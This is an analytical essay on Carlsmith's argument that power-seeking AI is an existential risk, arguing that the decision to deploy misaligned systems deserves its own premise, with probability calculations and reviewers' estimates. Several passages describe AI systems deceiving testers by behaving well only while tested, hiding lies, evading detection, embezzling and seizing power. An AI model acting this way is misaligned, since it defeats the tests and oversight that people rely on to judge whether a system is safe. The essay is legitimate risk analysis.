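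Carlsmith illustrates how usefulness could overcome caution by imagining that scientists have engineered chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. For the right rewards, the chimpanzees can and will design vaccines, invent clean energy technology and devise winning political or military strategies. But they don't care about being helpful for its own sake, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more food and entertainment.

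When the next pandemic arrives, people will feel strong pressure to ask the chimpanzees for a vaccine. Others will want their help to win a Senate race or make a billion dollars, and people who refuse to use them will start losing to those who do. The chimpanzees may cooperate well at first, but they will have more opportunities to take power as people rely on them in more places.

The thought experiment is persuasive about temptation, and it explains how a system could behave well at first and badly later without ever having lied. But it relies on what readers find plausible about other people, and it can't show how often real decision-makers would give in. It also leaves little room for their other options, such as using the chimpanzees only for vaccine research and keeping them out of the Senate.

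The scientists in the example already know the chimpanzees might seize power, and Carlsmith thinks people could deploy dangerous AI just as knowingly. When people are dying of cancer, rivals are gaining ground and billions of dollars are at stake, he expects some decision-makers to set aside a danger that sounds like science fiction. He thinks some would even accept a real, though probably not overwhelming, risk of their own death or permanent disempowerment. People have risked their lives for glory, military victory and scientific discovery, so personal danger won't necessarily stop them.

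Cases like this complicate the definition of misalignment, because if the designers thought the system would probably seek power and deployed it anyway, it is unclear whether its power-seeking is unintended. Carlsmith counts the power-seeking in these cases as unintended but not unforeseen, and admits that this isn't particularly principled. He thanks Grace for emphasising the problem and refers readers to her post about Bob. If he had decided otherwise, his argument would cover only developers who were mistaken about their systems, which would exclude Bob.

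Deception makes mistakes more likely. A system with long-term objectives has a reason to pass its tests, because deployment gives it more influence. Carlsmith cites an early and very simple case from the computer scientist Charles Ofria's work on the evolution of simulated organisms. To limit how fast they replicated, Ofria tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and start again afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to slow down at random, which let some get through.

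Ofria's test removed the organisms that failed it, including those that were fast and easy to catch, and left those that were fast and hard to catch, though none of them planned to deceive anyone. Carlsmith worries that an APS system could evade a test on purpose. He expects weaker systems to lie clumsily at first, as children do, which would at least alert developers to the problem. But adults who can tell when a child is lying may not catch someone much cleverer than they are. Other AI systems might help detect the lies, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that the deception will always work. He also thinks it requires a fairly specific combination of motives, and is unsure how common that will be.

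### Why warnings might not be enough

Carelessness and deception would both matter less if people learned from early failures. Carlsmith uses *warning shots* to mean cases in which people notice and correct unintended power-seeking in comparatively weak systems. He expects a good number of them and thinks they should make people very worried. Some researchers find the prospect reassuring. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same horrible way.

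Carlsmith thinks this is too optimistic, because developers may notice a problem without being able to solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. If developers penalise a system every time they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't catch. If warning shots become rarer because systems have learned to avoid detection, developers could easily mistake this for success and conclude that the earlier failures happened because the systems weren't clever enough. The period in which systems misbehave openly could also be short, since understanding why power is useful is closely related to understanding why getting caught would be bad for them.

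The other reason is that people may understand the warning and carry on. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably cautious actors will know that existing AI agents would seek power in certain realistic circumstances, and that others will use the agents anyway. This would pressure the cautious actors to use them too. He again compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the highest levels of government began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. He accepts that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which would make it easier to act on.

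Carlsmith also gives examples that support Garfinkel. Like Grace, he mentions restraint over nuclear power and human cloning, and he attributes part of the retreat from nuclear power to high-profile accidents. He also thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted that more countries would have nuclear weapons than now do. A frightening AI failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans that would be politically impossible beforehand. The historical cases therefore support both sides, and Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that premise 4 is false, partly because he hopes people will heed the warning shots.

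### Where deployment sits in the list

Carlsmith's list has no premise saying that people will deploy misaligned systems. Premises 2, 3 and 4 each cover part of that subject, and where the report places it varies somewhat from page to page.

In the introduction, Carlsmith's premise 2 is that there will be strong incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems. In the chapter on probabilities, where he gives it 80%, he writes only "build". Someone who expects companies to make powerful agents and keep them locked away should reject the longer version but could accept the shorter one. Carlsmith's explanation of the 80% fits the shorter version better, because he attributes his doubt mainly to the possibility that agents won't be very useful or necessary and doesn't mention people refusing to use them. Elsewhere in the report he lists the danger of APS systems as a reason developers might prefer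 other kinds, much as Grace does, but he doesn't mention it when explaining the 80%. Even the longer version covers only incentives to deploy APS systems in general, not willingness to deploy one that looks dangerous.

Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building two kinds of system, one of which must be superficially attractive to deploy. Whether a system is attractive depends on people as well as on engineering. When Carlsmith explains his 40%, he says that regulation, liability and public backlash make a doubtful system less attractive, while competition and recklessness make some people willing to deploy it anyway. His figure therefore combines a judgement about how hard alignment is with a judgement about how much risk people will tolerate. In a shorter version of the argument that leaves out the incentives premise, he lowers the figure to 35%, since fewer misaligned systems would look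 attractive if there were less reason to want APS systems.

Premise 3 also depends on deployment in another way. Whether a system is *practically* aligned depends on the inputs it will meet, and these depend on how people use it. For example, a system that would seek power only if it were given control of a bank account is practically aligned unless its owners give it that control. So to judge how hard it is to build practically aligned systems, a reader must already have some idea of how carefully people will use them.

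Deployment itself comes in premise 4, which is that "some deployed APS systems" will do great damage by seeking power. For this to be true, somebody must have deployed such systems, the systems must encounter inputs that lead them to seek power, people must fail to respond adequately to earlier warnings, and the damage must exceed $1 trillion, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith assigns all of this a single probability of 65%.

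Two readers could agree on that number but disagree about the probabilities behind it. One might think it 95% likely that someone will deploy a misaligned system, and 68% likely that great damage will follow if they do. The other might put deployment at 70% and the damage at 93%. Both products are about 65%, but the first reader should want better ways to contain systems after release, while the second has more reason to work on the decision to release them.

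Carlsmith's chapters separate building from deploying more clearly than his premises do. The report discusses deployment at length before it gives the probabilities. But most people who encounter the argument second-hand see only the six premises, and they may not notice that deployment raises any questions of its own.

### What later versions keep

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reduces the argument to four claims: some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk, some capable systems will develop misaligned goals, some of those systems will seek power, and their power-seeking will disempower humanity, which will be an existential catastrophe. An appendix table lists these claims beside Carlsmith's premises, with a blank opposite premise 2, on incentives to build and deploy. The counterpart to premise 3 is about misaligned goals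 and doesn't mention how attractive the systems are, and the counterpart to premise 4 omits the word "deployed".

Hadshar notes in passing that a system's faulty goals would do great harm only if they were subtle enough for people to deploy it in an important setting, but different enough from the intended goals to have terrible results there. Hadshar also points out that a system with the wrong goal will often do its job badly. For example, a program that has learned to associate rulers in photographs with malignant tumours will make poor diagnoses when given more varied pictures. If bad goals usually cause poor performance, people are unlikely to deploy systems with very bad goals. This is a significant argument against the risk, but it does not clearly belong under any premise of the four-part version.

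A flaw in a system's objective can survive until deployment if the people responsible are measuring the same wrong thing. One of Hadshar's real cases shows this, though it did not involve power-seeking. A healthcare screening system deployed in 2019 predicted patients' future costs as a way of estimating how ill they were. Because unequal access to care meant less money was spent on Black patients, the system rated them as less ill than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Its cost predictions could be accurate and still mislead doctors about who needed help.

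In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), Carlsmith announced a version of his report less than half as long as the original, for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, one of the collection's editors, takes the six premises from this version and labels them Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. He says his only other change was to remove the conditions, so that each premise stands as a separate claim.

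This wording, which is almost identical to the abstract of the 2021 report, covers incentives to build the systems but not to deploy them. All that remains of the deployment chapter is the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy" in the Alignment Difficulty premise. That phrase describes only how the systems look to a potential user. The Power Seeking premise is that some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and it doesn't require anyone to have deployed them.

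Thorstad's 2024 paper mentions one objection about people's choices. A critic might argue that nobody able to build such systems would have a strong incentive to do so, for financial or political reasons. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) lists ways of resisting the same six premises but omits this objection. The remaining objections are about whether the technology is feasible, what disempowerment would involve and whether it would be so bad.

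In the 2026 paper, Thorstad also reconstructs a supporting argument, absent from the earlier lists, for the claim that AI systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power. Its opening premise, labelled Misaligned Deployment, is that humanity will soon "develop and deploy" a wide range of misaligned agents. This is the first of the premises discussed here to include the act of deployment, though it also covers development.

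Thorstad considers only technical reasons in support of it. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, systems may learn goals that work in training but fail elsewhere, and misaligned goals may be hard to detect. The difficulty of detection would help explain why someone might deploy a bad system by mistake. Thorstad's reasons don't include profit, competition or differences in caution, which take up much of Carlsmith's chapter.

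Thorstad replies that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, and its deployment would not be surprising, but it would hardly disempower humanity. For the argument to work, the agents must care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that they would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve their goals. Thorstad doubts that developers will produce agents like that. To illustrate this, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

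This is some evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as crudely as the machines in older thought experiments. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, because a deceptive system would have good reason to give the same answer.

Thorstad could also have objected that, other things being equal, the more extreme an agent's misalignment is, the more likely somebody is to notice it and decide not to use the agent. Even if developers did produce agents willing to sacrifice humanity, a defender of Misaligned Deployment would still need the material in Carlsmith's deployment chapter to explain why people would deploy them.

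## What the argument loses when the two questions are merged

Merging two claims does no harm if they are always both true or both false. We can test this for demand for AI agents and use of a misaligned one by looking for a case of every combination. *Demand* here means that people want agents enough to pay for building them, which is narrower than Carlsmith's "incentives". *Use* means that a misaligned agent has real influence on the world because somebody deployed it, whether or not they knew it was misaligned.

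### Four possible worlds

Suppose that in each of these worlds people are able to build highly capable agents but can't reliably give them the right goals.

In the cautious world, shipping companies everywhere want agents to run their operations. Developers build several, but during testing some of them move money into unauthorised accounts. The developers keep those agents off the market and sell weaker software that asks a human to approve every payment, even though customers complain and still want the agents.

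In the reckless world, the demand and test results are the same, but one developer releases its agent anyway because a rival is about to release one and most of the damage would fall on other people.

In the unwitting world, shipping companies want only forecasts of delays. A developer trains a system to make them, and the system learns to make plans of its own because planning improves its forecasts. Nobody thinks to look for this, and the companies install the system and act on its forecasts.

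In the quiet world, companies again want only forecasts. A university group builds an agent out of curiosity, with no buyer waiting for it, and switches it off when it misbehaves.

The cautious and reckless worlds have identical demand, but only the reckless one has a misaligned agent in use. The unwitting world also has one in use, though nobody wanted an agent. So neither claim implies the other.

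| World | Grace's three claims | Carlsmith's six premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | The takeover claim is false, for a reason missing from the outline | Premise 4 is false, and perhaps premise 3 |
| Reckless | All can be true, with no sign that anyone knew the danger | All can be true, with no sign that anyone knew the danger |
| Unwitting | All can be true, though demand did nothing to make the first one true | All can be true, if "incentives" has Carlsmith's broad meaning |
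| Quiet | No takeover, again for a reason missing from the outline | Premise 2 is false |

Matching different authors' claims like this is always a bit rough. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk*, a spreadsheet that does this for many sources, includes a warning to read the matches as closely related concepts rather than identical terms.

The cautious world causes the most trouble for the three-claim version. Agents in that world have bad goals and the future turns out fine, so the claim that bad goals would very probably lead to a bad future must be false there. But Grace's reasons for that claim are all about how superhuman systems might gain power. A reader may find nothing wrong with these reasons, since the agents might well gain power if someone deployed them. With Carlsmith's list, the reader can at least say that premise 4 is false because nobody deployed the systems. If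 the failed tests also made the systems unattractive to everyone, premise 3 may be false as well.

In the reckless world, Carlsmith's list does no better than Grace's. His premise 3, as worded in the chapter on probabilities, covers systems that would be misaligned if deployed "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this". The wording deliberately includes both decision-makers who know and those who don't, so all six premises could be true whether or not the people who released the system knew it would be misaligned. Carlsmith distinguishes the two cases in his deployment chapter and in his comments on premise 3, but not in the premises themselves.

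In the unwitting world, a reader who takes "incentives" in the everyday sense would reject premise 2, since nobody wanted an agent, and wrongly conclude that the danger had passed. Carlsmith writes that he would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if agents turned out not to be uniquely useful. That comfort is justified in the quiet world but would be a mistake in the unwitting one.

### What a merged premise hides

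*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, also from AI Impacts, later summarized the case. In this summary, humans will build agents but won't work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The agents will be very capable "and so gain the power to achieve their goals", and AI systems will therefore control most of the future.

The inference from competence to power combines two claims: that a highly competent agent could gain power if it had the chance, and that people will give it the chance. If people are cautious and don't, even extremely competent agents gain no power. A reader who is 90% sure of the first claim, but only 60% sure that people would give such agents the chance, should assign the two together a probability of 54%, but will assign 90% if they overlook the second claim.

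Most spoken arguments about AI have more premises than this. When Koçak and colleagues filled in the unstated premises behind speakers' conclusions, the typical argument had four to seven premises, and the longest had fifteen. A short list of premises may just be incomplete.

The merged premise also makes it easy to assume that a particular agent will be used because agents in general are valuable. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2018 that people and the free market demand agents. In Branwen's example, people want a machine that makes them money rather than excellent advice about which share to buy. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of very bad outcomes and worries about many systems failing at once may "slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". Both statements may be true. Even under constant demand for agents, a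 developer can refuse to deploy a particular one, just as a car maker can refuse to sell a fast prototype whose brakes failed in testing.

Merging the two questions also leaves objections about caution without a premise of their own, so a critic has to direct them at a claim about something else. Suppose the critic says that no board of directors would approve an agent that had embezzled money in testing. This is a weak objection to the claim about demand, because the directors may badly want an agent that doesn't embezzle. It is just as weak against the claim that AI systems could overpower humanity, because the embezzling agent might be able to do so. A defender of the argument can therefore answer both versions of the objection well without ever explaining why the board would approve the agent. Grace did something similar with her own remarks about trust, which she placed under the takeover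 claim.

The argument from human frailty has the same difficulty. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* begins the argument with the premise that AI poses an existential risk only if humans are frail. This premise is about how people behave, so it doesn't fit under AI systems' goals or abilities. If the argument for catastrophe had a separate premise about use, supporters of the frailty argument could say that nobody would deploy a misaligned agent unless they were careless, greedy or short-sighted.

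Stated like that, the claim is also easier to test. It describes the reckless world well, but the developers in the unwitting world didn't know what they had made, and it seems a stretch to call this frailty. If the word includes that kind of ignorance, it covers almost any mistake, and advice to reduce human frailty just tells people to stop making mistakes.

### Not knowing, being fooled and going ahead anyway

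People who deploy a misaligned agent may lack evidence that it is misaligned, may have misleading evidence arranged by the agent, or may know the danger and accept it. If the premise is only that people will build and use agents, it does not distinguish these cases, which need different remedies.

A small calculation shows why lacking evidence differs from being deceived. Suppose a developer begins by thinking that a new system is as likely as not to be misaligned. The developer then runs a test that every aligned system passes and that 80% of misaligned ones fail. If the system passes, the probability that it is misaligned falls to

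0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

Now suppose that misaligned systems can recognise the test and always behave well during it. A pass then provides no evidence about whether the system is misaligned, so the probability stays at 50%. The developer sees the same result in both cases. The company in the earlier example, which would deploy below about 22%, would go ahead if it believed it was in the first case and hold back if it believed it was in the second.

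If the problem is a lack of evidence, a better test helps. With a test that catches 95% of misaligned systems, the chance that a system is misaligned despite passing would fall to about 5%. If the system is deceiving its testers, a more thorough test of the same kind helps only if the system can't tell it is being tested. Neither kind of test would stop the other company in that example, which deploys even when the chance of misalignment is 90%, but having to pay for the damage might.

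Sorting disasters by who intended them doesn't bring out these differences either. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort scenarios in which AI kills all or almost all humans into five pathways. The killing is intended by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself, or it is unintended. They point out that humanity has to avoid all five to survive. The taxonomy is useful for separating a terrorist attack from an accident. But if an AI intends to kill everyone, the scenario goes in the same category whether the people who released it had been fooled, had never checked, or had read the test results and ignored them.

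### Refusing to build and refusing to release

Refusal has a place in the two-premise argument from *AI Survival Stories*, in which AI becomes extremely powerful and then destroys humanity. One of the four ways Cappelen and colleagues think humanity might survive is a "cultural plateau", where humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.

All the bans they describe would stop dangerous systems from existing. A mild one would allow current systems but nothing much stronger, although they worry that the limit would be vague. A stricter one would outlaw machine learning, and the strictest would outlaw artificial computation altogether, for instance by banning programming languages. Governments might enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by controlling the specialised chips that large models need. A strong taboo, like the one against human cloning,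 might also work.

The cautious world is much harder to classify. Its developers have built the powerful systems, which rules out a plateau, and the systems have bad goals, which rules out alignment. That leaves what Cappelen and colleagues call oversight, which means reliably detecting and disabling systems that have the goal of destroying humanity. Oversight fits a developer who catches an agent plotting and shuts it down. It fits less well if the developer doesn't deploy the agent only because they can't tell whether it is safe, since nobody has detected a bad goal.

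Refusing to build AI and refusing to release it also require different things of people. Cappelen and colleagues say that for a ban on research, the relevant decision-makers must become convinced that AI is extremely dangerous and that the risks outweigh the benefits, and must then coordinate well enough to stop. The ban must also last, because they are considering survival over a few thousand years. Refusing to release is easier to do once, since a company can decide on its own not to release a product. But it may be harder to keep up, because every other company with a dangerous product would have to make the same decision, and make it again with each new version.

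The two kinds of refusal also affect each other. Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the more promising routes to a ban. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and a frightening AI failure might do the same for powerful AI. Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely. For an accident to lead to a ban, it must also be obvious that an AI system caused it and that a small technical change wouldn't have prevented it. Even then, people may keep developing AI, just as they have kept using cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

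Most accidents the public hears about will probably involve systems already in use. So on this route, whether people keep building more powerful AI depends on what happened when they used weaker systems. The two-premise argument cannot show that dependence, because its first premise is only about whether AI becomes extremely powerful.

A similar gap appears in Cappelen and colleagues' discussion of regulation. They compare licensing, where a company must show that its product is safe before releasing it, with liability, where the company may release the product but must pay if it causes an accident. They suggest that people who are counting on accidents to bring about a ban may have reason to prefer liability, since it is less likely to prevent the accidents. This odd result follows from their framework. Both measures act directly on the decision to release, but without a premise about that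 decision, it is easy to judge them by their effect on a later ban. If we add the premise, licensing can make that premise less likely to be true by keeping some products off the market, and liability can do so by making bad release decisions more expensive for the company.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh objects to what she calls a "deploy and hope for accidents" strategy. A regulator who weakens safety rules in the hope of an accident would arguably be using the victims merely as a means to protect everyone else. Some dangers also build up without early accidents. Banks reduced their cash reserves for decades before the 2008 financial crisis, but they could borrow from one another when they ran short. As a result, there were few failures to prompt stricter rules before the whole system became fragile.

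Vredenburgh doesn't expect careful reflection to do much better. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid choices with a high enough chance of very serious harm. But each choice to develop or deploy one more slightly better system may add almost nothing to the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule forbids any release with more than a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, and that each release has a 0.1% chance. The rule permits every release, but after a thousand independent releases the chance of catastrophe is about 63%.

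A separate premise about deployment has this difficulty too. It may come true through thousands of releases that each looked reasonable, rather than through a single decision, so anyone estimating its probability has to consider the whole series.

The debate about the paper shows how easily the question of whether people will build powerful systems gets overlooked. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc criticises only what Cappelen and colleagues say about alignment and assumes that people have built extremely powerful systems, so the criticism doesn't cover refusal to build them. Svarc points out that nation states favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but this alone hardly shows that powerful states will destroy humanity. Showing that would require a mechanism, including the weapons involved and the psychology of the people in charge of them. It also isn't enough that power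 is useful for most goals. A parent needs some money and influence to look after children, but doesn't benefit from pursuing ever more of both regardless of the consequences.

Svarc presents these as points about AI systems' goals, and most of them are. But a full mechanism for AI catastrophe would also have to include how the systems gained access to weapons, laboratories or power stations. Either people gave them access or the systems broke in. If people gave them access, the decision to deploy them is part of the missing mechanism.

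### What Carlsmith's shorter version implies

The four worlds show that demand and use can come apart, but not how often they would. Carlsmith's figures provide a rough indication for a closely related pair of claims. In the appendix to his report, he compresses the six premises into three:

| | Premise | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
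| 2 | Practically PS-aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 35% |
| 3 | Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. | 20% |

The product is about 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the longer list.

The incentives premise has gone, so the 35% has to cover worlds with strong incentives and worlds without them. Carlsmith's longer list gives strong incentives 80%, and gives the alignment premise 40% if they exist. Together these account for 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 of the 35 percentage points. The other three must come from the 20% of cases in which incentives are weak. If *x* is his implied credence in the alignment premise in those cases,

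0.35 = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × *x*,

so *x* is 15%. Carlsmith never states this number, and it is sensitive to rounding. If he had rounded to 35% from anywhere between 32.5% and 37.5%, *x* could be as low as 3% or as high as 28%.

The lower figure reflects Carlsmith's point that misaligned systems look less attractive when there is little reason to want APS systems at all. A buyer might accept a somewhat worrying agent if it doubles profits, but not if it does nothing the old software couldn't.

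*x* would be 40%, the same as with strong incentives, if incentives and the alignment premise were independent, and zero if the premise could never be true without strong incentives. Carlsmith's figures put it in between, so he treats the two as distinct but correlated claims. This is only indirect evidence about deployment, because the alignment premise is that misaligned systems will look attractive, not that anybody will use them. But attractiveness is the part he says depends on incentives, and it is also what would lead somebody to use such a system.

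The two totals are slightly inconsistent. Every catastrophe that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter list can't be less probable than the longer one. To reach 5.1%, the final 20% would need to be about 23%. Carlsmith rounds both totals to 5% and regards small differences as noise, so the mismatch matters little for his conclusion, but it does show how hard it is to estimate a premise that combines so many questions. His 20% covers whether anyone deploys misaligned systems, how people respond to warnings, how much damage follows, whether the damage grows until humanity is disempowered, and whether that would be a catastrophe.

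### The case for a shorter list

Some people think splitting an argument into many premises is a greater danger than merging them. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to a little under 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's reasoning, his chance of passing the other two was at most 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

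The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. According to the AI Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy*, Silver may have been right to think Trump's nomination unlikely in advance. His mistake was to give a candidate who had already won the early contests only an even chance at each later stage. In a passage quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky guesses that Silver pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, and didn't imagine what he himself would believe about Trump after those wins.

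People can make the same mistake with a separate premise about deployment. The premise is about what people will do in a world where they can build powerful agents, want them badly and have found them hard to align. Someone who pictures today's managers reading a worrying test report may give the premise too low a probability, because by then companies might already depend on agents for much of their business.

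Yudkowsky also argues that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Carlsmith gives a probability of 65% to his premise 4, which a reader could divide into three stages: somebody deploys misaligned systems, the systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power, and the damage passes $1 trillion. If the reader is reluctant to go above 80% for any stage and gives each one 80%, the product is 51%, and the total risk falls from 5.1% to 4.0% without any new evidence. Yudkowsky advises giving up the method entirely.

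Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks the real figure is much higher. Soares shares the worry about multiplying stages and thinks a list of things that must all go wrong is misleading, because survival requires many things to go right. Someone would have to solve alignment, and every developer would then have to use the solution, so each extra requirement would make the outlook worse. Soares also expects people to respond so incompetently that they could fail even if alignment weren't especially hard. But that expectation is about what people will do with dangerous systems, so it fits naturally under a premise about deployment.

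A simpler argument for merging the two questions is that the profit motive explains both building an agent and releasing it. A company that spends billions on an agent because it expects to make money will probably want to sell it, so demand should raise the probability of use. But the profit motive can also discourage release, because an agent that steals from its customers will drive them away. The profit motive favors building useful agents fairly consistently, but its effect on releasing a suspicious one depends on who would notice the problem and who would bear the losses.

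The argument from deception is harder to answer. If a system hides its goals so well that it passes every test, the people in charge have no warning to ignore. They release what looks like an excellent product, and demand alone explains why. A separate premise about deployment then adds almost nothing.

How much this matters depends on how common successful deception is. Carlsmith is unsure about that, and expects ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems ahead of time if systems don't successfully deceive their testers. People may have some reason to doubt even a perfect deceiver. If they have caught weaker systems cheating on tests, they know that a clean result from a stronger one may mean little, as in the calculation where a pass left the probability at 50%. They would still have to decide whether to release a system despite that doubt.

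Carlsmith accepts that multiplying many premises may bias his estimate downwards, which is partly why he wrote the shorter version. If the bias were strong, the shorter version should have given a higher estimate than the long one, but its estimate was slightly lower. This is weak evidence against a strong bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He also replies that a short list can hide conditions, that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some events really do depend on a long series of conditions. He suggests it might well be valuable to expand his list further, to bring out any conditions still hidden in it.

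A reader worried about the fallacy can keep the premise and assign it a high probability. If undetected deception or competition makes deployment nearly certain, the right probability might be 98%, which would hardly lower the overall estimate. Omitting the premise has the same effect on the calculation as assigning it 100%, so anyone who would hesitate to assign 98% has even more reason to keep it.

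## What forecasters said, premise by premise

Two groups have put their own probabilities on Carlsmith's six premises. Nobody asked either group how likely someone is to deploy a misaligned system, so we have to infer their views on that from their probabilities for the neighbouring premises and from their comments.

### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked for reviews of a draft of his report, and twelve are public. The reviewers include philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist reviewed it anonymously. Ten reviews came out before October 2022, Eli Lifland's came out that month, and Ben Levinstein's came out in July 2023.

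Most reviewers filled in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form that follows the report chapter by chapter. After the chapter on incentives, they gave a probability that there would be strong incentives to "build" APS systems. After the chapter on deployment, they could comment on whether it was persuasive, but the probability they gave was for premise 3, on how hard aligned systems are to build. A reviewer who doubted that people would use a misaligned system had to include that doubt in the probability for premise 3 or for premise 4, labeled High-Impact Failures on the form.

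Eleven reviewers gave figures for both premise 2 and premise 4:

| Reviewer | Incentives (premise 2) | High-Impact Failures (premise 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 90% |
| Lifland | 90% | 90% |
| Wallace | 80% | 95% |
| Aschenbrenner | 80% | 65% |
| Garfinkel | 80% | 50% |
| Tarsney | 80% | 40% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% |
| Anonymous 2 | 50% | over 80% |
| Nanda | 50% | 63% |
| Anonymous 1 | 50% | 10% |
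| Thorstad | 20% | 30% |
| *Carlsmith* | *80%* | *65%* |

(Soares skipped the incentives premise and gave a single 95% to everything after alignment difficulty.)

Four reviewers gave the incentives premise the same probability as Carlsmith did, but their figures for premise 4 range from 40% to 95%. The three who gave incentives 50% differ even more on premise 4, from 10% to over 80%. So a reviewer's view of the demand for agents was a poor predictor of whether they expected deployed agents to do great damage.

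Reviewers who were high in one column tended to be high in the other. Kokotajlo and Lifland are high on both, and Thorstad is low on both. The rank correlation, which runs from 1 when two lists put people in the same order to −1 when the order is reversed, is about 0.6. Strong demand may make people readier to deploy, or some reviewers may just be more worried about AI in general, but eleven people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

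David Wallace and Anonymous 1 both put the overall risk at about 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, and suspected that nobody could build one without learning a lot about its goals. But he thought great damage was almost certain if people did build them and misaligned ones were much easier to make. Anonymous 1 gave a 36% chance that the first three premises would all be true, but then gave premise 4 only 10%, because they were optimistic that warning shots and feedback would prevent serious failures.

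Anonymous 1 also rejected Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. If the earlier example had three developers instead of 20, the chance that at least one deploys a dangerous system would fall from 64% to 14%.

### What the reviewers wrote about deployment

Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes as an optimist about warning shots, wrote that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views most. He especially liked the example of the superintelligent chimpanzees. Even so, he put the overall probability of catastrophe at only 0.4%.

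Garfinkel's main disagreement was about alignment, and he gave premise 3 only 15%. With his other figures unchanged, even certainty about premise 4 would only have doubled his total, to 0.8%. He imagines a robot whose trainers penalise it for anything close to violence, and also for walking through the one fire exit in the training building. In a new building the robot uses the fire exits, so it is misaligned, but it still doesn't hurt anyone. He also points out that no sensible way of making trousers produces a pair that explodes. He thinks it is an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a crashing plane.

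Garfinkel found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately because he didn't know what $1 trillion of damage by an AI system would look like. The damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic, or a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would be much stronger signs than others that humanity might lose control. He would have preferred to skip premise 4 and estimate the chance of disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without doing any "damage".

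Skipping premise 4 would have solved Garfinkel's problem but made deployment even harder to find in the list. Neel Nanda instead wanted to add a separate variable for warning shots. He also thought Carlsmith relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis to explain deployment and wrote too little about bias. The same objection applies to the earlier formula, in which a company weighs its gains against the probability *p* that its system is misaligned. A manager who has spent three years on a product may read an ambiguous test result as a pass, so bias can lower the company's estimate of *p* before it weighs the decision.

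Lifland pointed out that people may also deploy systems that are not even superficially attractive. For instance, a government losing a war might deploy an agent that has openly misbehaved in tests. Premise 3 wouldn't cover that agent, so the resulting catastrophe could be left out of the six-premise argument.

He also worried that the list encourages readers to picture one system and ask whether it would disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world can reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that would. That state is much harder to reach when many developers are involved. Carlsmith replied that such a state is necessary and that the report could perhaps have emphasized it more.

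Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that humans will give AI systems power voluntarily. Carlsmith discusses a related case in his replies to Garfinkel, in which AI systems end up in charge through a long series of trades. Each trade benefited everyone involved, but most people wouldn't have wanted the result if they had thought about it. He calls this an edge case for his definition of disempowerment. It is just as hard to fit under a premise about deployment, because nobody in it releases a system that looks dangerous.

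### The superforecasters

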